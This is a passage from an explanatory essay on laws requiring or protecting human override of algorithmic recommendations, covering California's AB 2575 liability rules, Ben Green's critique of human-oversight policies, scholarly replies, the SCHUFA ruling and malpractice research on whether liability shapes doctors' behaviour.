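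Suppose a program recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor gives it, and the patient's losses are $1 million. A jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the developer and 40 per cent on the doctor. If the court accepts that the doctor's failure to override the program was a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing. Under AB 2575, the developer would have paid about $600,000, leaving aside California's special rules on dividing damages. It could still have argued that the doctor deserved more of the blame, because the bill allowed evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

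This provision might have changed fewer cases than either side expected. Courts usually treat a later mistake as superseding only if it was hard to foresee, and a doctor's trust in software designed to advise her is easy to foresee. The provision's effect on overrides is also less obvious than the sponsors suggested, because it makes following the software slightly safer for the doctor. In the example, it reduces her share of the cost of wrongly following the software from $1 million to $400,000 and leaves the cost of wrongly overriding it unchanged. The stronger argument for the provision is that developers and hospitals can correct an error for every patient, while a doctor can catch it only one patient at a time.

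Newsom's reasons for rejecting this part of the bill are unknown. He did not discuss it in his veto message, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

### Ben Green's criticism

All these laws are based on the assumption that people can tell when software is wrong. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's recommendations, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

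Green argues from experiments and field studies that people generally cannot do what these policies rely on them to do. They follow bad advice, override good advice and misjudge both their own accuracy and the software's. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because it expected them to use their own discretion in weighing it. Green adds that when a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

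His remedy is to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision in question and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Later research gives Green some support. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one, so the option to override would have done little for the applicants whom the discriminatory system disadvantaged.

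One reply is that Green's evidence doesn't justify so general a conclusion. Allegheny County's call screeners, the spare-parts chain's merchants and the intensive care doctors in the simulation all corrected some of their software's errors. Their tasks and the kinds of error differed, so lawmakers writing one rule for all of them can't assume that oversight will work in any particular one. Green could accept all three results, since he asks for evidence about the particular job. The results are evidence that human oversight isn't hopeless, but they don't weaken the case for requiring an agency to test it first.

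Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price replied differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without thinking about what that person can do, but they point out that correcting errors is only one possible purpose. A person may also keep a service running when the software fails, explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or slow down a process that moves too fast. A man denied parole may reasonably want a person to hear him out even if the decision stays the same. This argument supports keeping a person involved, but it does not help an organisation that has promised its customers fewer errors.

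In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change the result, enough information to judge it, sufficient self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act mostly addresses power and information. A loan officer who wants to protect her bonus may have both and still approve whatever the software recommends. A ban on retaliation is meant to solve this problem, but it would not help if she couldn't tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

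Laws that apply only when software decides alone are easy to evade, because an organisation can add a person who approves everything. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender draws strongly on the score. The test is how people use the score in practice, so a lender can't rely on an employee's formal right to disagree with it.

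### Whether such laws change behaviour

No published study seems to have measured whether a law protecting overrides increases the number of justified ones. There has been little to measure, because the EU's duties and AB 1979 have not yet taken effect, Congress has not passed the Right to Override Act, and AB 2575 failed.

Research on malpractice shows that doctors respond to legal standards. In 2013, Michael Frakes studied American states that had stopped comparing doctors with others in their own area and started holding them to a national standard. The gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. In 2019, Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the US military health system who could sue with those who could not. Their results suggested that hospital spending was about 5 per cent lower where doctors were immune, with no measurable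 harm to patients. Neither study involved software, but they make it plausible that changes in liability would affect how doctors respond to algorithmic recommendations. They can't show whether the resulting overrides would be good.

A right to override seems less likely to achieve much on its own. Kentucky's judges had that right, but the state's bail recommendations still changed their decisions. Most of the doctors, judges and managers in the studies of overrides were already allowed to override, but they differed widely in how well they did it.

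California could provide a better test when AB 1979 takes effect in January 2027. Researchers could compare hospitals there with similar ones in other states before and after that date. Counting overrides would not separate good ones from bad, so reviewers would have to grade a sample without knowing which state each came from. The law's effect would still be hard to isolate because Senate Bill 503, which requires hospitals to monitor clinical AI for biased effects, starts on the same day. Better monitoring could change both the software and how often staff need to override it.
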